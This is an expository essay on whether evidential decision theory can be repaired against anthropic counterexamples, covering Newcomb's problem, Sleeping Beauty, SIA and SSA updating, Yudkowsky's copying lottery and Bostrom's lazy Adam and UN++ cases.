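# Can evidential decision theory be repaired against lottery and copying counterexamples?

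## Evidential decision theory and choice among copies of oneself

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that a rational person chooses the act they would be gladdest to learn they had done, which is the act with the highest news value. Its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), ranks acts by what they cause. The two rankings agree for most everyday choices, since an act is usually good news only because of the good it does. They differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

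Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats an agent's choice as evidence about what another person with exactly the same mind will choose. Philosophers have therefore tested it on agents who have, or may have, copies. A copy is either a duplicate of the agent or the same agent at another time with memory erased, and no copy can tell which one he or she is. In several of these cases EDT seems to recommend bad choices, such as paying for an arrangement that makes a lottery win look likelier without making it any likelier. Philosophers have proposed several repairs, but each fixes some cases and gives up verdicts in others that a follower of EDT may have wanted to keep.

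### Good news and good effects

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write both theories in one notation, following Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*. Take an act A, and divide the facts that bear on its outcome into downstream factors C, which A causally influences, and upstream factors K, which it does not. With u for utility, and summing over every combination of K and C, the value of A is:

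EDT: V(A) = Σ Pr(K | A) · Pr(C | K, A) · u(K, C, A)

CDT: U(A) = Σ Pr(K) · Pr(C | K, A) · u(K, C, A)

EDT and CDT differ only in the first term. Under EDT the agent weights each upstream factor by its probability given the act, while under CDT the agent uses its unconditional probability. A factor is upstream if it is not downstream of the act, whether or not it comes earlier. For example, if I choose something today and lose all memory of it tonight, my choice tomorrow may well count as upstream of today's.

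Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960, is the standard case for telling the theories apart. A transparent box holds £1,000. A black box holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the black box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the black box if she predicted one-boxing, and left it empty if she predicted two-boxing.

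The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* works this through for an agent who is 95% confident of finding the million if she one-boxes and 5% confident of it if she two-boxes. Treating pounds as utility, EDT gives:

- one-boxing: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000
- two-boxing: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

CDT applies the same probability p of the million to both acts, because the choice does not affect the contents of the box. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing 1,000,000p + 1,000, so two-boxing is better by £1,000 whatever p is. EDT recommends one-boxing if it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001 compared with two-boxing, so the predictor need not be highly accurate.

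In *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, Lewis (1988) granted that the noncausal theory is simple, elegant and powerful, but objected that it "commends an irrational policy of managing the news". On this view, the one-boxer gives up £1,000 to receive a good sign about a box whose contents she can't alter. Isaacs and Levinstein quote his blunter remark that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational".

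One-boxers reply that they tend to leave with a million while two-boxers leave with a thousand. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answered that two-boxers never had a million to choose, since the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. But he also showed that a predictor cannot reward whichever choice EDT condemns, except by surprise, because once the agent believes that a choice brings a million, EDT favours that choice. One-boxers therefore never have to admit that foreseeable riches go to people whom EDT counts as irrational, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

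Isaacs and Levinstein think Lewis was right to accuse EDT of managing the news but wrong to rest the charge on Newcomb's problem, because other theories also recommend one-boxing. Functional decision theory, for example, tells the agent to choose as if she were settling what her decision procedure outputs wherever it runs, including in the predictor's forecast. Its formula has the same form as CDT's, but with a different division between what is upstream and what is downstream of the choice, and it can't be accused of managing the news. The argument against EDT would be stronger if it used a case that only EDT gets wrong and where the right answer is less disputed.

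### From a predictor to a copy

The predictor in Newcomb's problem matters only because her forecast matches the agent's choice, and the choice of another agent who thinks alike can match it too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two partners each decide whether to confess. If both confess, each serves 5 years; if both stay silent, each serves 1. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves 8. Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same, with each prisoner facing a Newcomb problem.

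Suppose you care only about your own sentence and are 80% confident that your partner will choose as you do. Under EDT, the expected sentence is 0.8 × 5 = 4 years if you confess and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if you stay silent. Silence is better whenever your confidence in a match is above two thirds. With an exact duplicate who is certain to do what you do, the comparison is 5 years for confessing against 1 for silence. Under CDT you confess in every version, because your choice doesn't affect your partner's, and confessing shortens your sentence by at least a year whatever your partner does.

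In this example you know that the partner exists. Cases are harder when you don't know how many copies of you there are and that number depends on what you are trying to find out.

### Sleeping Beauty

Adam Elga's 2000 paper put the Sleeping Beauty puzzle in the form that philosophers now discuss. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) follows the usual schedule, in which she wakes only on Monday if the coin lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

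Halfers answer 1/2. According to *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), they reason that Beauty expected on Sunday that she would wake up, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking and should keep her original probability.

Thirders answer 1/3. On waking, Beauty faces three possibilities: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. The two tails awakenings feel exactly alike, so she should think them equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, since the researchers wake her on Monday either way and could even leave the toss until Monday night. All three possibilities are therefore equally likely, at 1/3 each. Frequencies also support this answer. In a thousand runs there would be about 500 heads awakenings and 1,000 tails awakenings, so about a third of awakenings would follow heads. Halfers can accept that count and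 reply that about half of the runs would still be heads runs.

The dispute is about self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when one is rather than what the world is like. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the question is how the self-locating fact "I am awake now" should affect Beauty's belief about an ordinary fact, how a coin landed.

### Three rules for updating

The answers generalise into rules. The LessWrong essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* compares them by asking how likely the evidence "I observe this" is in a given world, where the description of the world leaves out which observer is you. Let n(w) be the number of observers in world w who have exactly your evidence. Let N(w) be the number of observers in w who belong to your reference class, the set among whom you treat yourself as a random draw. The likelihood L(w) is then:

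- Self-Indication Assumption (SIA): L(w) = n(w)
- Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA): L(w) = n(w) / N(w)
- Minimal-reference-class SSA: L(w) = 1 if n(w) is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

Each world's new probability is its old probability multiplied by L(w), rescaled so that the new probabilities sum to 1. Only the ratios between likelihoods matter, so SIA's likelihoods can exceed 1 without causing problems.

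SIA weights each world by the number of observers in it who share your evidence, n(w). SSA weights each world by the fraction of its observers who share your evidence, n(w)/N(w). The minimal rule, also called compartmentalised conditionalisation, is SSA with the reference class restricted to people who have exactly your evidence. N(w) then equals n(w), so the fraction is 1 in every world where someone has that evidence, and the rule only eliminates worlds where nobody does.

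The essay traces the disagreement to two questions: how likely was I to exist, given this world, and if I exist in it, how likely was I to be one of the observers who see this? An SSA reasoner with a wide reference class answers "certain" to the first and n(w)/N(w) to the second. An SIA reasoner agrees about the second but holds that my chance of existing was proportional to the number of observers, N(w). Multiplying the two answers cancels N(w) and leaves n(w). This is also why the choice of reference class stops mattering once SIA joins SSA, as *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* points out, provided the class includes everyone who might have seen what I saw. Under the minimal rule, both answers are "certain", on the ground that I could only ever have been the person I am.

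Applied to Beauty, the rules give the following. The last column supposes that, on Monday, someone tells her what day it is.

| Rule | L(heads) : L(tails) on waking | Heads, on waking | Heads, once told it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1 : 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| SSA, reference class = Beauty's awakenings | 1/1 : 2/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SSA, reference class = her awakenings plus 98 other moments of experience | 1/99 : 2/100 | about 0.34 | about 0.50 |
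| Minimal-reference-class SSA | 1 : 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The third row is included because people often treat SSA as simply the halfer's rule. SSA does give the halfer's answer when the reference class contains only the awakenings in the experiment, as in *Anthropic decision theory*. If the class contains everyone's moments of experience, including the researchers' and Beauty's own on other days, her one or two awakenings are a tiny part of the total. Two awakenings are then almost twice as large a share as one, so an SSA reasoner using this wide class gives an answer very close to the thirder's.

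The last column shows where two kinds of halfer differ. Someone who applies SSA to the awakenings alone must become two-thirds confident of heads on learning that it is Monday, even if the researchers have yet to toss the coin. The minimal rule avoids this. On waking, its user gives a probability of 1/4 to tails and Monday and 1/4 to tails and Tuesday, so ordinary conditioning on "Monday" would also yield 2/3. Instead, she returns to Sunday's probabilities and rules out only the worlds in which no one has her new total evidence. The heads world and the tails world both contain someone with that evidence, so her probability for heads stays at 1/2.

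That indifference to numbers has its own drawback, as a case from Isaacs and Levinstein shows. Suppose a captive sees three flashes of light, forgetting each before the next. If a coin lands heads, they are green, green, red, and if it lands tails, they are green, red, red. He now sees red, which seems to be some evidence for tails. The likelihoods of seeing red given heads and tails are in the ratio 1 to 2 under SIA and are 1/3 and 2/3 under SSA, so both rules put heads at 1/3. They agree because the number of experiences is the same whichever way the coin lands. The minimal rule leaves heads at 1/2, because a red flash was certain to occur at some point either way. Isaacs and Levinstein note that philosophers often count this against the rule.

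### What the copying cases turn on

Nothing so far has involved a choice. Suppose that at every awakening someone offers Beauty a bet that wins her £a if the coin landed tails and loses her £b if it landed heads. Under EDT, and provided that accepting is not itself evidence about the coin, accepting beats declining by

t · a · (1 + c · v) − (1 − t) · b

where t is her probability for tails, c is how much likelier her other awakening is to accept if she accepts than if she declines, and v is what a pound paid to that other awakening is worth to her compared with a pound of her own. Each of these letters stands for an assumption, and the verdict in every copying case depends on all three.

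The update rule determines t. A rule that stops EDT from giving the bad verdict in one case can fail to do so in another, and no single rule works in all the cases.

The value of c depends on how strongly one's act is evidence of what the copies do. In Isaacs and Levinstein's main case, the agent is certain that he always decides the same way when he sees the same thing, so c equals 1. This assumption may be too strong for real agents. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes people who share the same evidence and know that they reason alike, but who may still choose differently because of unconscious factors, so c falls below 1. Conitzer argues that an act may also be evidence of what the agent does when her information is different but "symmetric", as when two situations differ only in an irrelevant detail. CDT ignores all this evidence because one's act does not affect the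 other awakening's choice, so c drops out of the sum.

Whether an agent values its copies' payoffs as its own determines v. For Beauty, v = 1 is natural, because she keeps both Monday's and Tuesday's winnings. A duplicate keeps his own winnings, and a selfish agent may not care about them, in which case v = 0 and the correlation adds nothing to the value of a choice, however strong it is. *Anthropic decision theory* even identifies the reference class with the people Beauty cares about. By contrast, *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that it is odd for beliefs about a coin to depend on how altruistic the believer is.

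Most critics use one of two tests to judge whether a verdict is bad. One is whether the choice is optimal ex ante, meaning that it belongs to the policy that looks best before the experiment, given the probabilities held then. For example, if Beauty's bet wins £1 on tails and loses £1.50 on heads, a policy of always accepting is worth ½ × £2 − ½ × £1.50 = £0.25 on Sunday, so it beats always refusing.

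The other test is the Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable as each is offered but that together lose money whatever happens. Someone who pays 60p for a ticket worth £1 if a coin lands heads, and 60p for one worth £1 if it lands tails, is sure to lose 20p. Most Dutch books in this literature are diachronic, meaning that the bookmaker offers some bets on Sunday and others when Beauty wakes, when her probabilities may have changed.

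The arithmetic of a diachronic Dutch book is clearer than what it proves. A sure loss may be evidence against the way Beauty forms beliefs or the way she turns them into choices, or it may show only that she had no chance to commit herself on Sunday. According to *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), diachronic Dutch book arguments have generally favoured thirders, though some philosophers hold that a halfer can resist them, particularly by adopting EDT. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) rejects the usual premise that Beauty should maximise the expected value of her bets, and finds that if she instead follows a strategy that is optimal in the long run, the halfer is vulnerable to these books but the thirder is not.

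## Copying yourself if the lottery ticket wins

In Sleeping Beauty, the researchers decide how often Beauty wakes. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagined a lottery player who controls her own copying and seems able to use it to win.

The player is a conscious computer program, so a computer can pause her, copy her and start her again. She buys a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning and has the computer pause her just before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of her and wakes them for ten seconds, long enough for each to see that she has won. It then pauses the copies, merges them into one program and restarts that program. If the ticket loses, the computer just wakes her. To merge two copies, the computer compares them bit by bit and keeps the bits that match. If any bit differs, it deletes the whole program.

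Yudkowsky made it a quantum lottery, so that every ticket wins somewhere. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a random event happens, each in its own branch of the world. Each branch has a weight, called its measure, equal to the probability physicists would ordinarily give that outcome. The branch in which the player wins has a measure of one billionth.

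Suppose a trillion copies have a trillion times as much experience as one person. For those ten seconds, the winning branch has a weight of 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000, and the losing branch about 1. The odds are therefore 1,000 to 1 that the player will next see a message saying she has won. She can't tell how many processors she is running on, so she should notice nothing when the copies merge, and a little extra computing power seems to have won her the lottery.

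Yudkowsky counted copies because of Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance out of scattered matter and briefly have the same experiences as some ordinary person. A big enough universe contains them. If the number of copies makes no difference, you can't use the fact that ordinary people outnumber Boltzmann brains to argue that you are probably an ordinary person.

### What each answer gives up

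One answer is that the trick works and the player can choose which branch she will experience, although anyone watching would see almost every player lose. Yudkowsky called this ability "anthropic psychic powers" and was reluctant to believe in it.

When Yudkowsky put the problem to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Bostrom suggested that the player should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. This breaks the law of total probability. A player who has won at five seconds will still have won at fifteen, and one who has lost will still have lost. Since the chance of having won at five seconds is 0.999, the chance at fifteen should be 1 × 0.999 + 0 × 0.001 = 0.999, but Bostrom's answer makes it one in a billion.

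Someone could also deny that extra copies add any weight to an experience. The player's chance then stays at one in a billion, but the problem about Boltzmann brains returns. The player may also be able to get around this answer by having each copy look at a slightly different scene, so that there are a trillion different experiences, and then having the copies forget the difference and merge.

A more radical answer is that there is no fact about which future person the player will be. On this view, someone tomorrow will have the player's memories and someone else will be Britney Spears, but neither continues the player in a sense that could justify expecting one life over the other. Yudkowsky couldn't accept this, because a selfish person could then jump off a cliff believing that somebody else would hit the ground.

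The last answer copies the rule that quantum mechanics seems to follow. When a quantum branch splits into a trillion branches, their measures add up to the measure of the original, and merging them preserves the total, so nobody could win a lottery by splitting this way. But Yudkowsky could not see how to write a similar rule for computers, where the number of processors can change and an operator can move processors from one set of minds to another.

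### Expecting to win and believing you have won

Katja Grace replied that the puzzle mixes up what the player should expect to happen to her with what someone who wakes up later should believe about her own situation.

Grace used a smaller lottery with an even chance of winning. The computer first wakes one copy of the player, whether she has won or lost. It then puts her back to sleep and wakes four copies if she won but only one if she lost. Counting copies in advance gives her a 4/5 chance of being a winner at the second waking, while multiplying the chances at each step gives her a 1/2 chance.

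Suppose a person's future follows only one copy whenever she splits. The player then has a 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 chance of becoming any particular one of the four winners, so her total chance of becoming a winner is 1/2. Someone who knows only that she is at the second waking should still be 80% confident that she has won, as SIA implies, because winning results in four people at that waking and losing results in one. If she learned she was the person the original player had become, her confidence should return to 50%. These answers don't conflict, because three of the four winners are not the original player's future self.

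If all four copies are instead equally the player's future, she has a 50% chance of becoming four people, which is different from an 80% chance of becoming one of them.

Grace also allowed for people who use "my chance of winning" to mean the share of their future selves who are winners. For them, the answer is 1/2 at the first waking and 4/5 at the second. These answers break no rule of probability, because someone at the second waking has a 4/5 chance of having a win in her past. Bostrom's answer can be defended in the same way.

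Grace's distinction removes the contradiction from the lottery but doesn't settle which of the three pictures is right. Although the single-future picture is the most natural, it requires a fact about which of four identical people the player has become, and none of the four could ever discover that fact.

### What EDT recommends before the draw

None of this is yet an objection to EDT. If the player cares about what she will experience next, and her copies' experiences count as hers, CDT also favours the trick, because copying causes the extra winning experiences.

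To test EDT, take a lottery in a single world, where the ticket either wins or loses. The chance of winning is one in a million, the prize is £1,000,000, and the copying costs £100. The player must decide before the draw. Arranging the copying has no effect on the draw and is not evidence about it, so the chance of a win is one in a million either way. Treating pounds as utility, EDT gives:

- arranging the copying: 0.000001 × 1,000,000 − 100 = −99
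- not arranging it: 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1

EDT therefore advises against it. SIA makes no difference, because exactly one person faces this choice whether the ticket is going to win or lose. (Under SSA with a reference class that includes the later copies, the arrangement would even be bad news, and the player would do better to promise copies if she lost.)

The player might want the ten seconds of joy for their own sake, and add up the joy of all her copies. With Yudkowsky's numbers, the arrangement produces on average a thousand experiences of winning, or nearly three hours of joy. She might reasonably pay for that, but the copying would cause the extra joy, so a follower of CDT with the same tastes would pay too.

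### When the copies face the same choice

EDT has a problem when the winner's copies are themselves deciding whether to arrange the copying. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* mentions the general objection that someone who combines EDT with SIA or SSA can end up "managing the anthropic news". The essay cites Yudkowsky's puzzle as an example but doesn't work through a case. The following example shows how the objection would go.

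The draw has taken place, but the player hasn't seen the result. She may pay £100 to switch on a machine that copies her only if her ticket has won. If it has, the machine makes copies until there are a billion of her. Each copy has her memories up to the moment before she decided and faces what looks like the same decision, although the copies' switches do nothing. All of them choose as she did. The machine then merges them into one person, who collects the £1,000,000, and every copy cares about that person as her own future self.

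Let p be the chance that the ticket won, one in a million, and let N be the billion people who face the decision if the player pays and has won. SIA then gives the four possibilities these weights:

| Choice | Ticket | Prior chance of that result | People facing the decision | SIA weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Won | 0.000001 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Pay | Lost | 0.999999 | 1 | 0.999999 |
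| Don't pay | Won | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Don't pay | Lost | 0.999999 | 1 | 0.999999 |

So, given that she pays, the probability that her ticket has won is:

Pr(win | pay) = pN / (pN + 1 − p) = 1,000 / 1,000.999999 ≈ 0.999

Given that she doesn't pay, the probability that her ticket has won is still one in a million. The news value of paying is about £998,900, and that of not paying is £1. A follower of EDT who uses SIA will pay the £100, and would pay hundreds of thousands if she had to. A follower of CDT would not pay, because the machine can't change whether the ticket has won.

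Paying doesn't help anyone win. If a million players pay, about one will have a winning ticket, and the same is true of a million who refuse. The players who pay hand over £100 million between them and get nothing for it. But 0.999 is still the correct proportion of people who are in a world where the ticket won, among all those who face the decision and pay, counting every copy.

The example depends on the copies sharing one outcome. If they stayed separate and divided the prize, each would get a tenth of a penny, and a selfish player would keep her £100. The example works just as well without merging if winning brings something the player wants for its own sake, such as a cure for a disease.

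Replacing SIA with SSA doesn't help if the reference class is wide. Suppose it contains ten billion other people. If the player has paid and won, about 9% of all observers face the decision, while if she has paid and lost, only one in ten billion does. The odds of a win, given that she pays, are still about 909 to 1. Minimal-reference-class SSA does block the result. Someone faces the decision whether the ticket has won or lost, so the chance of a win stays at one in a million, and EDT then advises against paying.

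The essay replies that these cases are no different in kind from older counterexamples to EDT that don't involve copies. In the Smoking Lesion, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, so smoking is evidence of cancer even though it doesn't cause it. In XOR Blackmail, a perfect predictor sends you a letter asking for money only if exactly one of two things is true: a disaster has happened, or you will pay when you get the letter. Under EDT you pay, although paying can't affect whether the disaster has happened. The essay defends paying, arguing that anyone who receives the letter and refuses will find that the disaster has happened. It adds that a follower of EDT who considers the problem beforehand can commit to not paying.

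But the way you count people matters in only one of the two cases. Everyone who receives the letter and pays finds that there was no disaster, however you count them. Among those who pay for the copying machine, one in a million has won if you count players, and 99.9% have won if you count copies. So someone could take EDT's advice about the letter and reject its advice about the machine by refusing to count copies. The essay's author can't do this while defending SIA and the wider forms of SSA.

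### Changing what the player values

One proposed repair changes what the player wants. Armstrong (2011), in *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*, replaced the question of what she should expect with questions about what she would trade. He used a single-world lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of winning and a trillion copies, and he measured value in chocolate bars.

Armstrong started from his own intuitions. He used SIA for beliefs. Before the copying, he wanted to maximise the average welfare of his future copies, because a hundred copies doing exactly the same thing seemed no better than one. After the copying, he cared only about himself, unless he was about to be deleted or merged.

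These intuitions make his choices inconsistent over time. Before the draw, he wouldn't give up a bar so that each copy could have two if he won, since that chance is worth only two millionths of a bar. After the draw, but before he sees the result, SIA makes a win a million times more likely than a loss, so he would give up one bar for two if he has won. His earlier self would give something up to stop his later self from making this trade.

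A dealer could exploit Armstrong by, for example, charging him half a bar before the draw to cancel the offer, charging him another half afterwards to restore it, and then making the trade. Armstrong would almost certainly lose the lottery and end up two bars poorer. He concluded that his intuitions were "terminally wrong".

A commenter disagreed, and compared the case to temporary amnesia. Suppose you know that you are about to have a breakdown, during which you'll wrongly believe that you are about to die. In that state you'd refuse to give up one chocolate bar now for five later. It would make sense to pay someone two bars now to make the trade for you, because you'd end up three bars ahead. You'd be overriding your later self's choice because he will have lost information, even though he will share your basic values. The lottery player likewise starts out knowing that she is not a copy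 and then loses that knowledge. This is a fair defence of the change of mind, but the player still loses the chocolate.

In *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma II* (2011), Armstrong looked for values that would prevent the reversal. He assumed that:

- having more copies is neither good nor bad in itself
- no one would pay to change a choice that a future copy will make, or the other way round
- all copies make the same choices about purely personal matters
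- no copy has a special status

He deduced that all copies must share the same values, and that each must care about the sum of all the copies' personal welfare. Goals that concern the world in general, such as ending hunger, count once however many copies there are.

The reversal then disappears. Two bars for each of a trillion copies, at a one-in-a-million chance, are worth two million bars before the draw, so the player wants the trade both before and after the draw. But the new values also have odd results. A commenter imagined that ten extra copies of you will exist briefly, and that you can choose between two bars for everyone while they exist and three bars for you alone afterwards. Adding up the welfare of all eleven people gives 22 against 3, so you should choose the two bars, even though the copies will soon merge back into you. Armstrong agreed that this was counterintuitive. He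 regarded his assumptions as ideals that one might want an AI to follow but that humans can't.

This repair doesn't help with the copying machine. The player there already cares only about whether one person ends up with £1,000,000, not about which copy she is. The problem comes from the probability of 0.999. Armstrong had set aside cases in which copies' choices are correlated, and the machine is such a case.

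Fixing the problem by valuing worlds also requires the player to stop using beliefs about which person she is. She would weight the winning and losing worlds by their chances before the draw and choose whatever does best overall, as if choosing a policy in advance. Paying is then worth −£99 and not paying £1. Armstrong moved in this direction in *Anthropic decision theory*, where he argued that the right choice in Sleeping Beauty depends on how much she cares about her other copies and whether they share her goals. In *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* (2018), he argued that anthropic probabilities are not a coherent idea and that problems about copies belong to decision theory.

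One of Armstrong's examples has the same structure as the lottery. If a coin lands tails, a machine duplicates you at once. If it lands heads, the machine waits a minute first. Under SIA, you should think tails twice as likely as heads during that minute and equally likely afterwards, although you knew all along that your opinion would change. Commenters replied that this is less strange than it sounds, because you know you are not a duplicate before the coin lands but not afterwards. You have lost information, so your probabilities may change predictably. If they are right, Armstrong's example gives a weaker reason to abandon these beliefs than the copying machine does.

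### Giving up anticipation

A player who cares only about how the world turns out does not need to ask "What will I see next?" A reader who had been thinking about copying puzzles since 1997 replied to Yudkowsky that evolution made people anticipate particular experiences, and that this habit will become harmful once minds can copy themselves and merge. Updateless decision theory does not use such anticipation. It selects a policy using the probabilities held before any observation.

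The same reader saw a serious drawback. Suppose someone is going to torture you in an hour. Should you first make 999 copies of yourself, none of whom will be tortured? Your chance of being the victim seems to fall to one in a thousand. But if you care only about what the world contains, copying doesn't help, because one person is tortured either way. Most people care a great deal about whether they will be that person. If the theory considers only worlds, it can't express that concern.

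The reader suggested settling such questions by asking which preferences would do best in evolution, but thought the answer might depend on which part of reality you looked at. Twelve years later, the reader knew of no significant progress and had mostly given up on the problem.

The concern may make no sense. In the discussion of *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, Armstrong argued that selfishness is incoherent for anyone who can be duplicated. His reasoning was that if a machine duplicates you and destroys one of the two bodies, you have just travelled, so you should care about whichever person survives. It would be odd to stop caring about either of them because both survived, so the two copies should care about each other as well. He later weakened this slightly, saying that the two copies must have the same preferences but that these could favour only one of them.

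Yudkowsky found arguments like this hard to accept. He said that a person can resolve to care only about future selves who win the lottery, but she will still wake up the next day and see that she has lost. Critics could reply that she is judging the result by her old idea of who she is. But most people would doubt that redefining "I" had spared them any disappointment.

A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* raised a more practical argument. If you expect your future selves to act on selfish values that conflict with your present ones, you have a reason to remove those values from yourself now. Most later people would then descend from people who had removed them. The commenter wasn't sure what followed from this, and the essay's author wasn't persuaded that it mattered. At most, the argument would show that selfish values tend to disappear, not that someone who still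 has them is making a mistake.

### Dividing a person's weight when she splits

The remaining repair lets the player keep her selfish concerns and her beliefs about which person she is. She follows the quantum rule and divides a world's weight among the copies in it. In the copying-machine example, each of the billion people gets a billionth of the winning world's weight. Their combined weight is one in a million, so paying is no longer evidence of a win, and under EDT she should not pay.

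This amounts to using SSA with a reference class of the player and her copies. It has the same drawback as in Sleeping Beauty, where Beauty becomes more confident in heads when she learns that it is Monday.

The weights can also depend on whether a machine makes the copies one at a time or all at once. Suppose it makes 99 copies of you, one at a time, always from the original. One argument, quoted in the discussion of *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Anthropic Trilemma*, is that you have a 50% chance of still being the original after the first step, half of that after the second, and so on. After 99 steps your chance is 0.5⁹⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²⁹. If the machine made all 99 copies at once and you divided the weight equally, your chance would be one in a hundred, even though the same hundred people exist at the end in both cases.

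A commenter there thought that multiplying the halves was a mistake, and that after the last step you should expect a 50% chance of being told that you are a copy. None of this affects the lottery, since the winners' weights add up to the same total however the machine divides them. It matters to anyone who still wants to ask which copy they will be, because the answer now depends on the history of the copying as well as on who exists.

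## Promising to create people if the unwanted outcome occurs

The player in the last section arranged for extra copies of herself to exist if her ticket won. If she uses SSA with a wide reference class, she does better to arrange for extra people to exist if it loses. These people can be anyone in her reference class, not just copies of her. The more of them she promises to create, the more confident she becomes that her ticket will win.

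*The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom 2001) makes the point with a story about a lazy Adam. Adam and Eve are the only people in the world, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. They also have a method of conceiving that can't fail. Adam is tired of hunting, so the couple form the firm intention to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The chance of this would ordinarily be, say, one in ten thousand. But if Adam uses SSA and counts everyone who will ever live, he can rest and expect a deer to appear.

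### Why an early observer expects few successors

The reasoning is easier to follow in a case that Bostrom calls the Incubator. A mindless machine in an otherwise empty world creates one person in cell 1 and tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine stops. If it lands heads, the machine creates 99 more people, one in each of cells 2 to 100. Everyone knows this, but nobody can see a cell number from the inside. If you are one of these people and use SSA, you reason as follows:

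- Inside the cell you have no evidence about the coin, so heads has a probability of 1/2.
- If the coin landed heads, you are one of a hundred people, and your chance of being in cell 1 is 1/100. If it landed tails, you are the only person and must be in cell 1.
- You step outside and see that you are in cell 1. Heads now has a weight of 1/2 × 1/100 and tails a weight of 1/2 × 1, so the probability of heads falls to 1/101.

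You would reason the same way if you drew ball number 1 from an urn that held either one ball or a hundred numbered balls.

With a wide enough reference class, it makes no difference whether the other people already exist or will exist later. Even if the machine waited to toss the coin until you had seen your cell number, you should still be 99% confident of tails. The doomsday argument applies this reasoning to the human species. About 60 billion people were born before you. Suppose you are 5% confident that there will only ever be 200 billion humans and 95% confident that there will be 200 trillion. Your place in the order of births is a thousand times more likely if the smaller total is correct, so your confidence in that total should rise to 98%.

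Adam's case differs from the doomsday argument because he chooses which outcome will lead to the later people. If a deer comes, he and Eve are the only two people ever to exist. If no deer comes, they are two of at least two billion people, or at most one in a billion. Multiplying each outcome's prior probability by the corresponding fraction gives 0.0001 × 1 for a deer and about 0.9999 × 0.000000001 for no deer, so Adam should be about 99.999% confident that a deer will come.

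The trick gets harder if Adam wants to repeat it. A deer on the first morning won't keep the population small if he is going to take the same gamble on the second. To expect a deer on ten mornings in a row, he would have to intend from the start to have about 10⁴⁰ descendants if no deer appeared on even one of those mornings.

The philosopher John Leslie thought that this kind of reasoning breaks down if the world is indeterministic, because nothing yet settles how many people there will be. Bostrom disagreed, and another of his examples seems to avoid the objection anyway. Adam shuffles a deck of cards, and Eve later decides she wants the top card to be the queen of spades. The couple resolve to have a child if it is any other card. The order of the cards already settles whether they will have descendants, and under SSA they should be almost certain that the queen is on top.

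### UN++ and Quantum Joe

UN++ is an imagined world government in the year 2100, powerful and stable enough to carry out any plan it adopts. Astronomers warn of a series of possible gamma ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of happening, that would damage human settlements. UN++ resolves that for each burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by some factor m.

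Take ten independent bursts and let m be 1,000. Without the resolution, the chance that none of them happens is one in ten billion. With it, under SSA, the chance is:

(0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,000))¹⁰ ≈ 0.91

Adam's story requires a world with two people in it, whereas people might one day be able to set up something like UN++.

Quantum Joe is an amateur scientist who has discovered that he is the only observer so far. He builds a device that outputs a digit from 0 to 9, each with a chance of one in ten, and connects it to a machine that will make ten thousand clones of him unless the digit is 0. If it is 0, the cloning machine is destroyed, and there will never be anyone else. Joe's confidence in a 0 should then be:

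0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10,001) ≈ 0.999

Joe's physics is correct, and he knows it. He is still 99.9% confident of a result that he knows has a 10% chance.

### A promise that seems to win the lottery

These cases are about belief, but adding a price turns them into choices. Suppose the player is alone in the world and holds a ticket with a chance p of winning £1,000,000. The draw has taken place, but she hasn't seen the result. For £100 she can set up a machine that will create N people if her ticket has lost. These people will know how they came to exist, so nobody else will ever have her present evidence.

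If she sets up the machine and has won, she is the only observer there will ever be. If she sets it up and has lost, she is one of N + 1. So under SSA:

P(win | resolve) = p / (p + (1 − p)/(N + 1))

With p at one in a million and N at a billion, this is 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.999999/1,000,000,001), or about 0.999. If she doesn't set up the machine, she is alone whether she has won or lost, and her chance stays at one in a million.

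Under EDT, setting up the machine has a news value of about 0.999 × £1,000,000 − £100, or £998,900. Not setting it up has a news value of £1. She should therefore pay for the machine, even if creating the people would cost her another £100 million. That extra cost lowers the news value by only about £99,900, because she is so confident that she will never have to pay it. If a million players in separate worlds follow this advice, about one will have won, and the rest will owe about £100 trillion between them.

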